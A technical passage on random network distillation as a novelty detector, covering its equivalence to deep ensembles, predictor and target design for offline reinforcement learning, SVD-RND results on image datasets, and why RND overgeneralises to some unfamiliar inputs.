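A particular RND pair and a particular ensemble will still give different numbers for the same input. The theorem covers one input at a time, but the argument extends to sets of inputs because each output's errors are jointly Gaussian across them. In the limit, the two detectors therefore have the same expected AUROC on any test set. RND also shares the weaknesses of ensemble variance. If all the members extrapolate the same way into a region without data, the ensemble's variance is low there, and so is RND's score.

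### Uncertainty and rarity

In the limit, both methods measure something other than how rare an input is. Osband and colleagues demonstrate the difference for an agent whose reward is a linear function of the observation plus noise. The agent's posterior uncertainty about the expected reward does not match a bonus based on a density model of the observations. Similarly, the input $(10,0)$ is very improbable under any density fitted to the benign data but has an ensemble variance of zero.

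Repeating an input in the benign data doesn't change $\Sigma(x)$ either, so a fully trained pair gives a score of zero both to an observation that appeared once in training and to one that appeared a thousand times. Osband and colleagues make a similar criticism of dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off units at random, because duplicating the entire dataset doesn't change its estimate. In a Bayesian model that allows for label noise, repetition reduces uncertainty. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, $n$ observations at one input leave a posterior variance of $1/(n+1)$ there.

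Frequency mattered in the two-weight example because training stopped before convergence. In the MNIST test, adding training images of a digit also added variety, which can lower $\Sigma(x)$ even when training runs to convergence. If a monitor is trained to convergence, a single anomaly in its training data is enough to make an identical one look normal.

An exploring agent also needs to know how uncertain its future rewards are, which the novelty of the current observation does not measure. Suppose one state always leads to another without any reward. Ignoring discounting, the two states have the same value, so those values should be equally uncertain. But Osband and colleagues prove that a common way of fitting the first state's value to the second's, with squared error and independent random variables, leaves no uncertainty in the first. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2026)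 addresses value uncertainty with an error similar to RND's, the squared difference between a learning network and a fixed random target.

### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

The variance of an ordinary deep ensemble is generally not a Bayesian posterior variance, even in the limit. For a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$ and noise-free data, the posterior variance is

$$\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

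$\Sigma(x)$ does not simplify to this form because it mixes two kernels, $\kappa$ from the random start and $\Theta$ from training. If the initial error had $\Theta$ as its covariance instead of $2\kappa$, the variance of the final error would equal this posterior variance.

Zanger and colleagues achieve this by changing the target, adapting an earlier construction for ensembles. The output of a network is linear in its last-layer weights, and the last layer's share of $\Theta$ turns out to equal $\kappa$. The predictor's random start already contributes that share to the initial error. The target must supply the rest, the share that comes from all the earlier layers. Their target is

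$$\tilde f(x)=\nabla_{\theta_0}\hat f(x;\theta_0)^\top\psi^* ,$$

where $\theta_0$ is a frozen copy of the predictor's initial weights and $\psi^*$ is a second random weight vector with its last-layer entries set to zero. In words, the target's output is the rate at which the untrained predictor's output would change if its weights moved in the direction $\psi^*$. Standard software can compute this as a Jacobian-vector product, without building the full matrix of derivatives. The target reuses the predictor's initial weights, but in the limit its output is statistically independent of the predictor's because $\psi^*$ is a separate draw.

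The linear encoder is a degenerate case. All its weights are in the last layer, so $\psi^*$ is zero and the target is the constant zero. The predictor starts with random weights and learns to output zero on the benign data, so predicting zero is the actual training task here, rather than an interpretation of it as in ordinary RND. The expected mean square of the predictor's output at a new input is $x_2^2$, which equals the posterior variance without a factor of $\tfrac12$.

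With this target, each output's error is a random draw from the posterior with its mean shifted to zero. To sample a possible function for a real task, one can add the error of a randomly chosen output to an estimate of the posterior mean. A model with $K$ outputs gives up to $K$ independent samples. These samples suit exploration methods that act on one plausible hypothesis at a time. For example, Osband and colleagues' agent picks one ensemble member at random for each episode and follows its predictions throughout.

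The mean has to come from a separate model trained on labels, and a monitor with only benign observations has no labels. The monitor can still use the variance, which has a clear Bayesian meaning, but this meaning doesn't make the variance better at separating normal inputs from novel ones. Zanger and colleagues tested how well the variant matches the theory but did not test it as an OOD detector.

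### The numerical test

Zanger and colleagues drew 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a three-dimensional standard normal distribution. They trained an ensemble of 512 separate two-layer networks to predict the sum of the three coordinates minus twice their product, and trained one RND model with 512 outputs on the inputs alone. They used gradient descent on all ten points at once, with a learning rate of 0.1. They then compared the ensemble's variance with RND's error at every test input for several network widths, and did the same for the Bayesian versions of both methods.

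The average squared discrepancy fell sharply as the networks became wider, and the fall was already visible at practical widths. The two methods' scores also became more correlated and closer in scale. Some discrepancy would remain even at infinite width, because each score is an estimate from about 512 random functions. The chi-squared formula implies that the two scores would typically differ by about 9% at any one input.

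This result supports the mathematics in a setting close to its assumptions. The experiment used three input dimensions and ten training points, a much smaller problem than one with camera images and thousands of robot runs. It also compared two uncertainty estimates with each other, so it does not show how well either separates benign inputs from anomalies.

### Where practice departs from the limit

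The equivalence requires the target, the predictor and the ensemble members to share an architecture and draw their starting weights from the same distribution. If the predictor has extra layers, the error is still Gaussian in the limit, but its variance depends on two different starting kernels and is no longer exactly $2\Sigma(x)$.

Zanger and colleagues also assume training to convergence, but the link with ensembles holds without it. Earlier in training, the factor $a(x)$ is smaller and changes with time, but it is the same for RND and the ensemble. Half the expected squared error therefore equals the ensemble variance as long as both have trained for the same time at the same learning rate. The Bayesian result does need convergence, because the expression simplifies to a posterior variance only with the final value of $a(x)$.

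The analysis also assumes infinitely small gradient steps on the whole dataset. In practice, people train on small random batches, often with Adam, which can lead to a different solution. The dataset must stay fixed too, which is true for a monitor but not for an exploring agent.

The most important assumption is probably that the networks don't learn features. At infinite width, the kernel never changes, so training cannot alter which inputs the network treats as similar. Networks of ordinary width do learn features. Zanger and colleagues cite work in which NTK predictions were accurate for sufficiently wide modern networks, but consider it an open question how far their equivalence holds when features change.

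Suppose the background colour in a robot's camera images varies but does not affect the correct action. An ensemble trained to predict the action may learn to ignore colour, and its members would then agree on an image with a new background. In RND, the random target's output still depends on colour, and the predictor has no labels from which to learn that colour is irrelevant, so the new background can raise the score. In the infinite-width limit, the ensemble could not learn to ignore colour either, and the new background would affect both methods' scores in the same way. If RND and an ensemble perform differently on real images, as in Ciosek and colleagues' tests of random priors, the difference must come from these departures from the limit or from changes to the method itself.

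## Network size, inputs and conditioning

The equivalence between RND and ensembles assumes that the predictor and target share an architecture and receive a single input vector. Working detectors often differ: the predictor may have more or fewer layers than the target, and the input may combine a robot's state with the action it is about to take. Two research groups tested RND on the same recordings of a simulated robot and reached opposite conclusions, possibly because one used a smaller predictor.

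### Penalising actions missing from a dataset

The groups were working on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. A network called the critic estimates the value of taking an action in a given state, and it may greatly overestimate actions that the dataset lacks. An offline agent cannot try such an action, see the poor result and correct the estimate. The error then spreads because the critic learns each value partly from its own estimate for the next step.

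Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed subtracting a novelty bonus instead of adding it. Subtracting it from the reward would achieve little, because every rewarded action comes from the dataset and should already have a bonus near zero. They subtract it from the value of the next action, so that the critic learns to predict

$$r+\gamma\bigl(Q(s',a')-b(s',a')\bigr).$$

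Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $s'$ the next state, $a'$ the action the agent would choose there, and $Q$ the critic's estimate. For RND, the penalty $b$ is a weight times the squared L2 distance between the outputs of the predictor and target networks, which both take the state and action as input.

RND performed poorly in these experiments. To find out why, the researchers used recordings of a simulated two-legged walker and compared RND's scores for the recorded action in each state with its scores for three substitutes: a random action, the recorded action plus noise, and an action recorded in a different state. The scores hardly differed. The researchers then tried a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an action and reconstructs it using the state. Its reconstruction error was mostly higher for the substitutes and grew with the noise.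 Results were similar for two other simulated robots.

Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore used the autoencoder. They suggested that RND suits images, where random convolutional networks are known to extract meaningful features, and does not carry over easily to continuous control.

### A replication with the opposite result

*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* repeated the walker test, using four layers each for the target and the predictor. RND now separated recorded actions from random and noisy ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained critics. The only discrepancy its researchers found in the earlier group's released code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than the target. They could not confirm that this caused the earlier result, because the earlier paper gives no settings for RND.

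The explanation is plausible, because a predictor that cannot fit the target has a high error on all inputs. Suppose an unfamiliar action adds 0.1 to the mean squared error. If recorded actions have an error of 0.001, the unfamiliar one scores about a hundred times as high. If they have an error of 1, it scores only 10% higher, and ordinary variation between inputs can hide the difference.

The replication is incomplete because it omits actions taken from other states. These are probably the hardest to detect, since each action is normal by itself and only its pairing with the state is wrong. Both groups also judged separation by looking at plotted distributions instead of computing an AUROC. The obvious way to settle the matter is to run the same code with both predictor sizes.

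### How large the predictor should be

An undersized predictor can reverse the ranking. Suppose the target is $f(x)=|x|$, the predictor is $\hat f(x)=cx$ with a single weight $c$, and the benign data are $-1$ and $1$. The average squared error is $c^2+1$, so training moves $c$ to zero. The residual distance $|f(x)-\hat f(x)|$ is then 1 at both benign inputs but only 0.5 at the new input $x=0.5$. More data or longer training would not help, because no value of $c$ fits both points.

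Enlarging the predictor removes this problem. According to *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, both Burda and colleagues and Ciosek and colleagues gave the predictor extra layers. The paper's own method omits them for low-dimensional robot states, because a predictor larger than the target sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs too. The paper reports no measured comparison to support this observation. Burda and colleagues worked with images, so the two choices do not necessarily conflict.

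There is no simple theoretical upper limit on the predictor's size. Ciosek and colleagues proved a lower bound on the novelty score that holds for a predictor of any size. But the bound may be tiny if the target is easy to extrapolate, and a large predictor can then bring the score close to zero.

Width seems to matter less than depth, though the evidence is limited. Jeong and colleagues varied the width of the predictor's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units on two-dimensional data and found that the smoothness of the score changed only slightly. But their target consisted of random cosine waves, which may be harder to copy than an ordinary random network, and they did not vary the number of layers in this test.

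A designer can check capacity by training several predictors and comparing their errors on held-out benign data and on altered copies of it. If the error on the training data stays high after long training, the predictor is probably too small. If the error is tiny on both benign and altered data, the predictor is overgeneralising, and a smaller predictor or a different target may help. The altered copies should include wrong pairings of normal parts, as well as random noise.

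### Joining a state and an action

The simplest way to feed a state $s$ and an action $a$ into an encoder is concatenation, which places the two lists of numbers end to end. The first layer then computes

$$W_s s+W_a a+b ,$$

followed by a non-linear function. Before that function, the contribution of the action is the same in every state. The network can still learn how the two interact, but only through its non-linear units.

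The alternatives multiply the two inputs directly. Gating computes one vector from each input and multiplies them entry by entry, written $\odot$:

$$\tanh(W_1a+b_1)\odot\sigma(W_2s+b_2) .$$

The function $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, so the state determines how much of each action feature gets through.

A bilinear layer gives every product of a state entry and an action entry its own weight. Its output number $k$ is

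$$\sum_{i,j}W_{kij}\,s_i a_j+\sum_i U_{ki}s_i+\sum_j V_{kj}a_j+b_k .$$

Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) feeds the action through the main network and lets the state rescale and shift each hidden unit:

$$\gamma(s)\odot h+\beta(s) ,$$

where $h$ is the vector of hidden values. When $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear in $s$, this is a bilinear layer in which each output uses only its own hidden unit. That makes it much cheaper. For a state of 17 numbers and a hidden layer of 256 units, a bilinear layer from 256 to 256 units needs about 1.1 million weights for the products alone. FiLM needs 9,216 parameters to compute $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

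Linear encoders show why products can help. Suppose a robot normally takes action 1 in state 1 and action 4 in state 2. With concatenation and no biases, the benign inputs $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$ span the plane, so a fully trained linear pair gives every input a score of zero. Adding the product $sa$ as a third input to both encoders changes the benign inputs to $(1,1,1)$ and $(2,4,8)$, which span only a plane in three-dimensional space. Both wrong pairings lie outside that plane, so they become detectable. Action 4 in state 1 gives $(1,4,4)$, with an expected mean-square score of 5.1, and action 1 in state 2 gives $(2,1,2)$, with a score of 1.3.

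Concatenation can also give a short input too little weight. If a designer concatenates a 512-number image embedding with seven joint angles and normalises all the inputs, the angles supply on average only 7/519, or 1.3%, of the variance in a random first-layer unit, assuming the inputs are independent. A faulty joint may then hardly affect the target's output.

### A good detector that is hard to minimise

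In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, an RND score with concatenation in both encoders separated recorded actions from unfamiliar ones, but the agent trained with it scored lower than an established offline method that uses no ensemble. The actor, the network that chooses actions, learns by following the gradient of the critic's value minus the RND score, so the score's gradient has to lead from an unfamiliar action back to a familiar one.

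To isolate this problem, the researchers removed the critic and trained the actor alone on three simulated robots. The actor only had to lower its score, the squared distance between predictor and target, while keeping its actions somewhat random. It should therefore have learned to imitate the recorded actions, which have the lowest scores. With every target design except FiLM, the actor's scores stayed far above those of recorded actions, and its actions sometimes moved further away from them. With a FiLM target, the actor reached low scores and imitated the recordings. Measuring how far its actions are from the recorded ones is important because an actor could also reach a low score with an unfamiliar action on which the predictor happens to match the target.

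A score with one input can show the same problem. Let the only familiar action be $a=0$, and let the score be

$$b(a)=a^2+0.05\,(1-\cos 60a).$$

A threshold of 0.15 on the score flags every action at least 0.4 away from zero and none within 0.1 of it. The ripple in the score is too small to change how these two groups rank, but it makes the gradient, $2a+3\sin 60a$, change sign many times. An actor that starts at $a=1$ and follows gradient descent with small steps therefore stops at about 0.93, where the score is still 0.88.

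*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* plots the downhill directions for a toy problem with four states and two-dimensional actions. Each state's recorded actions fill one corner of a square. The directions were noisy and pointed to the correct corner only from nearby when the target used concatenation, but they were smooth and pointed to it from everywhere when the target used FiLM. The researchers think something similar happens in larger problems but do not claim to have shown it.

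A monitor doesn't use the gradient of its score, so a bumpy score works as well as a smooth one if both separate normal and unfamiliar inputs equally well. FiLM's advantage in offline reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that it would improve a monitor.

### Comparing predictors

The researchers then kept the FiLM target fixed and compared four ways of joining state and action in the predictor's first layer. They trained agents on six datasets from a hopping robot and a walking robot, with three random seeds each. The scores measure how well the agent moves, scaled so that 0 matches a random agent and 100 an expert. Two datasets mix recordings from a mediocre and a near-expert agent, and the table shows their average score separately.

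| Predictor | All six datasets | Two mixed datasets | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 89.6 | 78.8 | 95.1 |
| Gating | 67.3 | 71.8 | 65.2 |
| Bilinear | 99.9 | 109.6 | 95.1 |
| FiLM | 95.0 | 106.4 | 89.4 |

Bilinear conditioning has the highest overall average, but its entire advantage over concatenation comes from the two mixed datasets. This may be because products help the predictor learn that one state can have two different normal actions, but two datasets and three seeds are weak evidence. Gating's low average comes mostly from the hopping robot, where it averaged 50.1, compared with 84.7 on the walker.

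The layer at which the networks join state and action also matters. In a test without a critic, the actor imitated the recordings best when the predictor joined them in its last layer and the target joined them in every layer. Bilinear layers throughout the target worked about as well as FiLM but required much more computation. The final design does not follow these results exactly. It uses a bilinear first layer in the predictor and FiLM in one late layer of the target.

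This design averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, the same as an ensemble method with up to 50 critics. The researchers chose the penalty weight separately for each dataset, with values from 0.1 to 25. On six maze datasets the design averaged 76.6. In a later table that Jeong and colleagues drew partly from earlier papers, the same kind of agent averaged 82.5 on locomotion but only 61.0 on the mazes. Yang and colleagues' version with several targets reached 85.9 on locomotion and 76.0 on the mazes. Different seeds, tuning or dataset versions may explain the same kind of agent's drop on the mazes, but the drop shows that the original figures are not very stable.

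Jeong and colleagues also compared three of these designs on two-dimensional shapes such as rings and spirals. They conditioned the predictor on the input itself and used an ordinary random network as the target. Judging by the plots, FiLM gave the smoothest scores and followed curved data best, while bilinear conditioning often sharply distorted the scores. The ranking was different in the robot tests, but those used a FiLM target, two separate inputs and a different measure of success. The gating predictor had 2,368 trainable parameters and the FiLM predictor had 6,816, while the target had 6,432 parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of conditioning from that of network size.

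### Raw observations or embeddings

Instead of the observation itself, both encoders can take an embedding $\phi(x)$ from a third network, which someone has already trained for another purpose and then frozen. The residual distance, here the plain L2 distance, becomes

$$d(x)=\lVert \hat f(\phi(x))-f(\phi(x))\rVert_2 .$$

If $\phi$ gives two observations the same embedding, they get the same score, and no choice of target or predictor can change that.

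A random target gives no priority to the parts of a raw observation that matter, so a harmless change can score higher than a strange object. Suppose the encoders are linear with standard normal weights, and the inputs are normalised images of 84 by 84 pixels. A strange object changes 400 pixels by one standard deviation each, and a brighter lamp changes all 7,056 pixels by 0.3 standard deviations. If both changes lie outside the span of the benign images, the expected mean squared error is 800 for the object and about 1,270 for the lamp. Recording benign images under varied lighting would reduce the lamp's score, because the predictor would learn how the target responds to brightness.

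Noise is another reason to avoid raw inputs. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid test, RND did far better with clean coordinates than with noisy pixels. The coordinates came from the simulator, so they were an ideal embedding that dropped all the noise and kept everything useful. A trained encoder usually keeps some noise and loses some useful information.

The encoder of a robot's policy is a convenient source of embeddings because the robot already computes them. Training on benign data teaches the encoder to represent whatever determines the right action, so it may learn to ignore the colour of the background, but it may also ignore a new hazard. If no person reached into the workspace during training, the encoder may not have learned to represent a hand, and the embedding may barely change when one appears. A detector built on this encoder could miss the hand for the same reason that the policy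 fails to react to it.

A general image encoder, trained on many varied pictures, is more likely to represent the hand. But many such encoders learn to give similar embeddings to cropped or recoloured copies of the same picture. This can hide a camera fault that shifts the colours, or a cup standing a few centimetres from its usual place. With either kind of encoder, the detector also depends on one version of that encoder. When a team retrains the policy, the same image gets a different embedding, so the team has to retrain the predictor too.

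Pre-trained features can also replace the random target rather than serve as input. Jeong and colleagues note that the earlier training then determines which differences between inputs affect the score. This is useful if the features ignore irrelevant differences, but the designer cannot directly set how far an input must be from the benign data to count as novel.

A team can train one RND pair on raw observations and another on embeddings, and raise an alarm if either distance exceeds its threshold. The pair on raw data can detect camera faults that the embedding hides, while the pair on embeddings is less likely to miss a small but important object in an image with thousands of pixels. If each pair raises false alarms on 1% of normal observations, the combination does so on at most 2%. Separate pairs also suit a robot with a camera and joint sensors, because they prevent 512 image features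 from outweighing seven joint angles. However, only a pair that receives both inputs together can detect a mismatch between an ordinary image and ordinary joint angles.

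## Unfamiliar inputs that receive a small distance

A predictor overgeneralises when it matches the target on inputs unlike its training data. Those inputs then get a small distance and are mistaken for normal ones. Burda and colleagues considered the extreme case, a predictor that copies the target everywhere, and did not find it on handwritten digits. Later researchers found partial failures, in which RND detects some kinds of unfamiliar input but gives others lower scores than normal inputs.

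### Photographs that score too low

Choi and Chung trained RND on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.211, so a house number scored higher than a CIFAR-10 photograph in only about one pair in five, compared with one in two for guessing. The AUROC was below 0.5 for eight of the twelve combinations of normal and unfamiliar images they tried.

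The training set sometimes had surprisingly little effect on the score. With a predictor trained on CIFAR-10, images from TinyImageNet, a more varied collection with 200 classes, scored higher than CIFAR-10 images in 92% of pairs, as they should. With a predictor trained on TinyImageNet, they still scored higher in about 82% of pairs, even though they were now the familiar images. The score evidently depended more on some property of the images than on the training set.

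A lack of fine detail is a likely reason for the small distances. When Choi and Chung blurred the CIFAR-10 test images, the average score fell from $5.63 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5.19 \times 10^{-5}$, and the blurred images scored lower throughout training. Adding random noise at right angles to the image, with 20% of the image's length, raised the average to $6.44 \times 10^{-5}$, which was the lowest result of 20 runs.

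The earlier linear example suggests a reason. A linear pair's score depends on how far the input extends in directions that the benign data barely cover. Photographs vary a lot in broad patches of light and colour but much less in fine detail, so the predictor learns the patches quickly and the detail slowly. Blurring removes some of the detail and therefore part of the error. House numbers are mostly plain shapes on plain backgrounds, so their error would be lower for the same reason. The predictor was also larger than the target, which may have made overgeneralisation worse.

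Other detectors have this problem too. Choi and Chung trained a generative model on the same photographs, and it also assigned higher probability to the blurred versions than to the originals. They cite earlier work in which such models assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to their own training data.

### SVD-RND

Their remedy, SVD-RND, uses blurred copies of the benign images as stand-ins for anomalies. It makes the copies with a singular value decomposition. Each colour channel $j$ of an image is a matrix of 32 by 32 pixels, which one can write as a sum of simple patterns:

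$$d_j=\sum_t \sigma_{jt}\,u_{jt}v_{jt}^{\top}.$$

Each pattern is the product of one column and one row of numbers, and the singular value $\sigma_{jt}$ is its strength. Setting the $K$ smallest non-zero singular values to zero removes the weakest patterns, which carry most of the fine detail. With $K=28$, at most four patterns per channel remain.

The method has one predictor but several random targets. Target $g_0$ belongs to the original images $D_0$, and each level of blur $i$ has its own set of blurred copies $D_i$ and its own target $g_i$. The predictor minimises

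$$\sum_{x\in D_0}\lVert \hat f(x)-g_0(x)\rVert_2^2+\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_{x\in D_i}\lVert \hat f(x)-g_i(x)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

and the novelty score is the squared distance to the original images' target, $\lVert \hat f(x)-g_0(x)\rVert_2^2$.

On a blurred image, the predictor learns to output, say, $g_1(x)$. The weights of $g_1$ and $g_0$ are independent, so the score is about as large as the squared distance between the outputs of two unrelated random networks. An unfamiliar image that is similarly smooth is likely to get a high score too. To produce the right output, the predictor has to distinguish originals from blurred copies, so training makes it partly a classifier. If $K$ is too small, the originals and copies look almost the same and the method fails.

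| Normal images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, RND | AUROC, SVD-RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.211 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.923 | 0.982 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.079 | 0.983 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.184 | 0.969 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.213 | 0.960 |
| LSUN | SVHN | 0.190 | 0.986 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 0.430 | 0.795 |
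| LSUN | CIFAR-100 | 0.467 | 0.801 |
| CelebA (faces) | SVHN | 0.410 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.743 | 0.963 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.741 | 0.964 |

These gains are large, but Choi and Chung chose the amount of blur using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar set, which a monitor's operator would not have. They therefore also tested a rule that needs only normal data. It spaces the levels of blur evenly by effective rank, a measure of how many singular values matter in an image. With four levels, the AUROC was 0.964 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.939 for TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10. With three levels, the TinyImageNet AUROC fell to 0.831. Most of the improvement therefore remains without tuning on anomalies, but the operator must still choose the number of levels.

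The type of alteration also matters. With Gaussian blur, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was only 0.624. Rotated copies raised it to 0.853 but lowered the AUROC against LSUN from 0.941 to 0.777. For faces, rotation worked slightly better than blurring against CIFAR-10 (0.979 compared with 0.963), and the two together reached 0.996. Faces are nearly always upright, so a rotated face is a useful example of an abnormal image. To choose good alterations, a designer needs some idea of what the anomalies will look like.

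SVD-RND's predictor also learned more about the content of the images. When Choi and Chung trained a linear classifier on the output of its fifteenth layer, the classifier labeled 55.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 42.1% for plain RND's predictor and 36.6% for random weights. Copying a single random network apparently does little to teach a predictor what the images show. With a deeper classifier, though, random weights did as well as SVD-RND (86.6% and 86.3%).

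### Image detectors in 2026

These results show how RND fails, but they are too old to show how well detectors can do on these images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to features from DINOv3, a large image encoder trained without labels. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC is between 0.983 and 0.997, depending on the encoder's size. For CelebA against CIFAR-10, it rounds to 1.000. CIFAR-10 is harder to separate from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects. The AUROC for that pair is 0.864 with the smallest encoder and 0.970 with the largest.

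Detectors built on smaller networks do less well. Pasarkar and Dieng compare twelve that use an image classifier trained on the normal classes, and their own reaches 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. SVD-RND reaches 0.964 without tuning on anomalies, but its blurring targets the weakness that this pair exposes. The best average AUROC is only 0.752 when the normal images come from ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and the unfamiliar ones come from SSB-Hard, a set of classes chosen to be difficult. The twelve detectors do not include plain RND. A team monitoring ordinary photographs now has little reason to train RND on raw pixels, but it can still run RND on features from a pre-trained encoder.

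### The circle with an empty middle

Jeong and colleagues plotted the score across a two-dimensional input space in which the training points formed a circle. Scores were higher in parts of the region outside the circle, but scores in the empty middle overlapped with those on the circle.

A ReLU encoder without biases shows why the distance can be small in the middle of the circle. Multiplying the encoder's input by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$, so the difference between the outputs of two such encoders also scales by $c$. At half the radius, the squared distance is therefore a quarter of its value on the circle in the same direction, and at the centre it is zero. When training makes the distance small on the circle, it also makes it even smaller inside. With biases the relation is no longer exact, but the example shows that an architecture can make a region look familiar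 without any data there.

These scores fail the criterion of Jeong and colleagues described earlier, which asks for low scores near the data and high scores far from it. Let $\rho(x)=\min_i \operatorname{dist}(x,x_i)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point, and let $E(x)$ be the squared distance between the two outputs, averaged over the outputs. The score separates inputs by coverage if there are radii $0\le r_{\text{in}}<r_{\text{out}}$ and levels $0\le\epsilon<\gamma$ such that

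$$\rho(x)\le r_{\text{in}}\;\Rightarrow\;E(x)\le\epsilon ,\qquad \rho(x)\ge r_{\text{out}}\;\Rightarrow\;E(x)\ge\gamma .$$

Any threshold between $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ would then pass every well-covered input and flag every poorly covered one. Inputs between the two radii may be passed or flagged. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the centre is at distance 1 from every data point, so with $r_{\text{out}}=0.5$ it must score at least $\gamma$.

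A nearest-neighbour detector meets this criterion automatically, because its score is $\rho(x)$. The criterion thus requires RND to agree with a nearest-neighbour detector on the clear cases without storing the data. Whether this is a good requirement depends on how distance is measured. Euclidean distance between raw pixels can be misleading. For example, a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If these are independent and normalised, two images are typically about 78 units apart, but a uniform grey image, with every value at the mean of zero, is only about 55 units from each. The grey image is therefore better covered, by this measure, than a new normal image. Jeong and colleagues accordingly let the choice of distance depend on the task and allow it to come from a learned representation.

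### Target variation and the predictor's guess

The wide-network theory gives a formula for the score at such points. Jeong and colleagues describe the random target by a kernel $k$, the covariance of one of its outputs at two inputs. The predictor has its own kernel $\Theta$, the neural tangent kernel. At a new input $x$, the trained predictor's output is a weighted sum of the target's values at the training inputs $X$, with weights

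$$A_x=\Theta(x,X)\,(\Theta(X,X)+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The small number $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible. It stands for a penalty on large changes to the weights, which ordinary RND training lacks. With infinitely many outputs, the score becomes the cross-kernel residual variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{cross}}(x)=k(x,x)-2A_x\,k(X,x)+A_x\,k(X,X)\,A_x^{\top}.$$

The first term is the variance of the target's value at $x$, which would be the expected squared error of a predictor that always output zero. The second subtracts twice the covariance between the prediction and the target's value, so the error is lower when the two vary together. The third adds the variance of the prediction, which increases the overall error if the prediction is unrelated to the target's value.

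With a single training point and a target variance of 1, the formula reduces to

$$1-2ak+a^2=(a-k)^2+1-k^2 ,$$

where $a$ is the predictor's weight on the training point and $k$ is the target's correlation between that point and $x$. Suppose the predictor extrapolates strongly, with $a=0.9$. If the target barely changes between the two points ($k=0.99$), the score is 0.028. If it changes a lot ($k=0.1$), the score is 1.63. The same predictor overgeneralises in the first case and not in the second, so looking at the predictor alone is not enough to find the problem.

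The right-hand side also implies that the score cannot fall below $1-k^2$, however the designer changes the predictor. This value is the posterior variance for one training point, and Ciosek and colleagues established the posterior variance as a lower bound for random priors in general. To guarantee a high score far from the data, the designer has to change the target so that $k$ is small there.

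### An ensemble would miss the same inputs

This analysis is consistent with Zanger and colleagues' proof that RND and ensembles are equivalent. If the target has the same architecture as the predictor and $\lambda$ goes to zero, the cross-kernel residual variance equals the variance of an ensemble of very wide networks with that architecture.

If wide RND gives the middle of the circle a low expected score, an ensemble of the same networks will also have a low variance there, so replacing RND with the ensemble would take more compute without solving the problem. This case is dangerous for a robot whose policy is one of these networks, because the policy may give a confident but wrong command when neither detector flags the input.

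### Easy patterns and hard patterns

To see what kind of target would help, Jeong and colleagues split the error on the training set into the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the predictor's kernel matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across the training points, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shows how easily the predictor learns that pattern. The expected squared error in pattern $i$, per output, is

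$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\right)^2\times u_i^{\top}k(X,X)\,u_i .$$

The first factor is the predictor's filter, the fraction of the pattern's squared size that remains after training, and the second is how much the target varies in that pattern. Let $\lambda=0.1$. An easy pattern with $\lambda_i=10$ has a filter of about 0.0001, so even a target variation of 100 leaves an error of about 0.01. A hard pattern with $\lambda_i=0.001$ has a filter of 0.98, but a target variation of 0.01 also leaves an error of about 0.01. With a variation of 1, the error would be 0.98.

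In ordinary RND, the target and the predictor usually have the same architecture, so their kernels tend to favour the same patterns. Most of the target's variation is then in patterns the predictor learns easily. By this account, the predictor overgeneralises because the target varies too little in the hard patterns to produce much error.

The formula describes errors on the training points, but a monitor needs large errors on new inputs. Without the penalty, $\lambda$ is zero and a fully trained predictor has no error on the training points in any pattern. Jeong and colleagues argue that the same covariance also governs errors elsewhere, but the split is exact only for the training set. They checked it numerically on 512 evenly spaced points, using a kernel calculation instead of a trained network, and the errors followed the predicted product.

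### A target made of random cosines

The designer can't easily compute which patterns are hard for a given predictor. Jeong and colleagues therefore replace the random network with a target whose smoothness they can set directly. Each output is a random wave, known as a random Fourier feature:

$$f_j(x)=\sqrt2\,\cos(\omega_j^{\top}x+b_j).$$

The entries of $\omega_j$ are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\alpha$, and $b_j$ is uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. These waves stay fixed, and the predictor learns to copy them as before. The covariance between two inputs is

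$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2}{2\alpha^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\alpha$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before the target's values at those inputs are unrelated. When the inputs are a distance of 1 apart, the correlation between these values is 0.61 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$. A small bandwidth gives the target rapid waves, which put more of its variation into the hard patterns.

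We can work out what this does in the middle of the circle. Suppose the data cover a circle of radius 1 completely. By symmetry, the best guess for the target's value at the centre that is a weighted sum of its values on the circle is a multiple of their average. The expected squared error of that guess is

$$1-\frac{1}{I_0(1/\alpha^2)} ,$$

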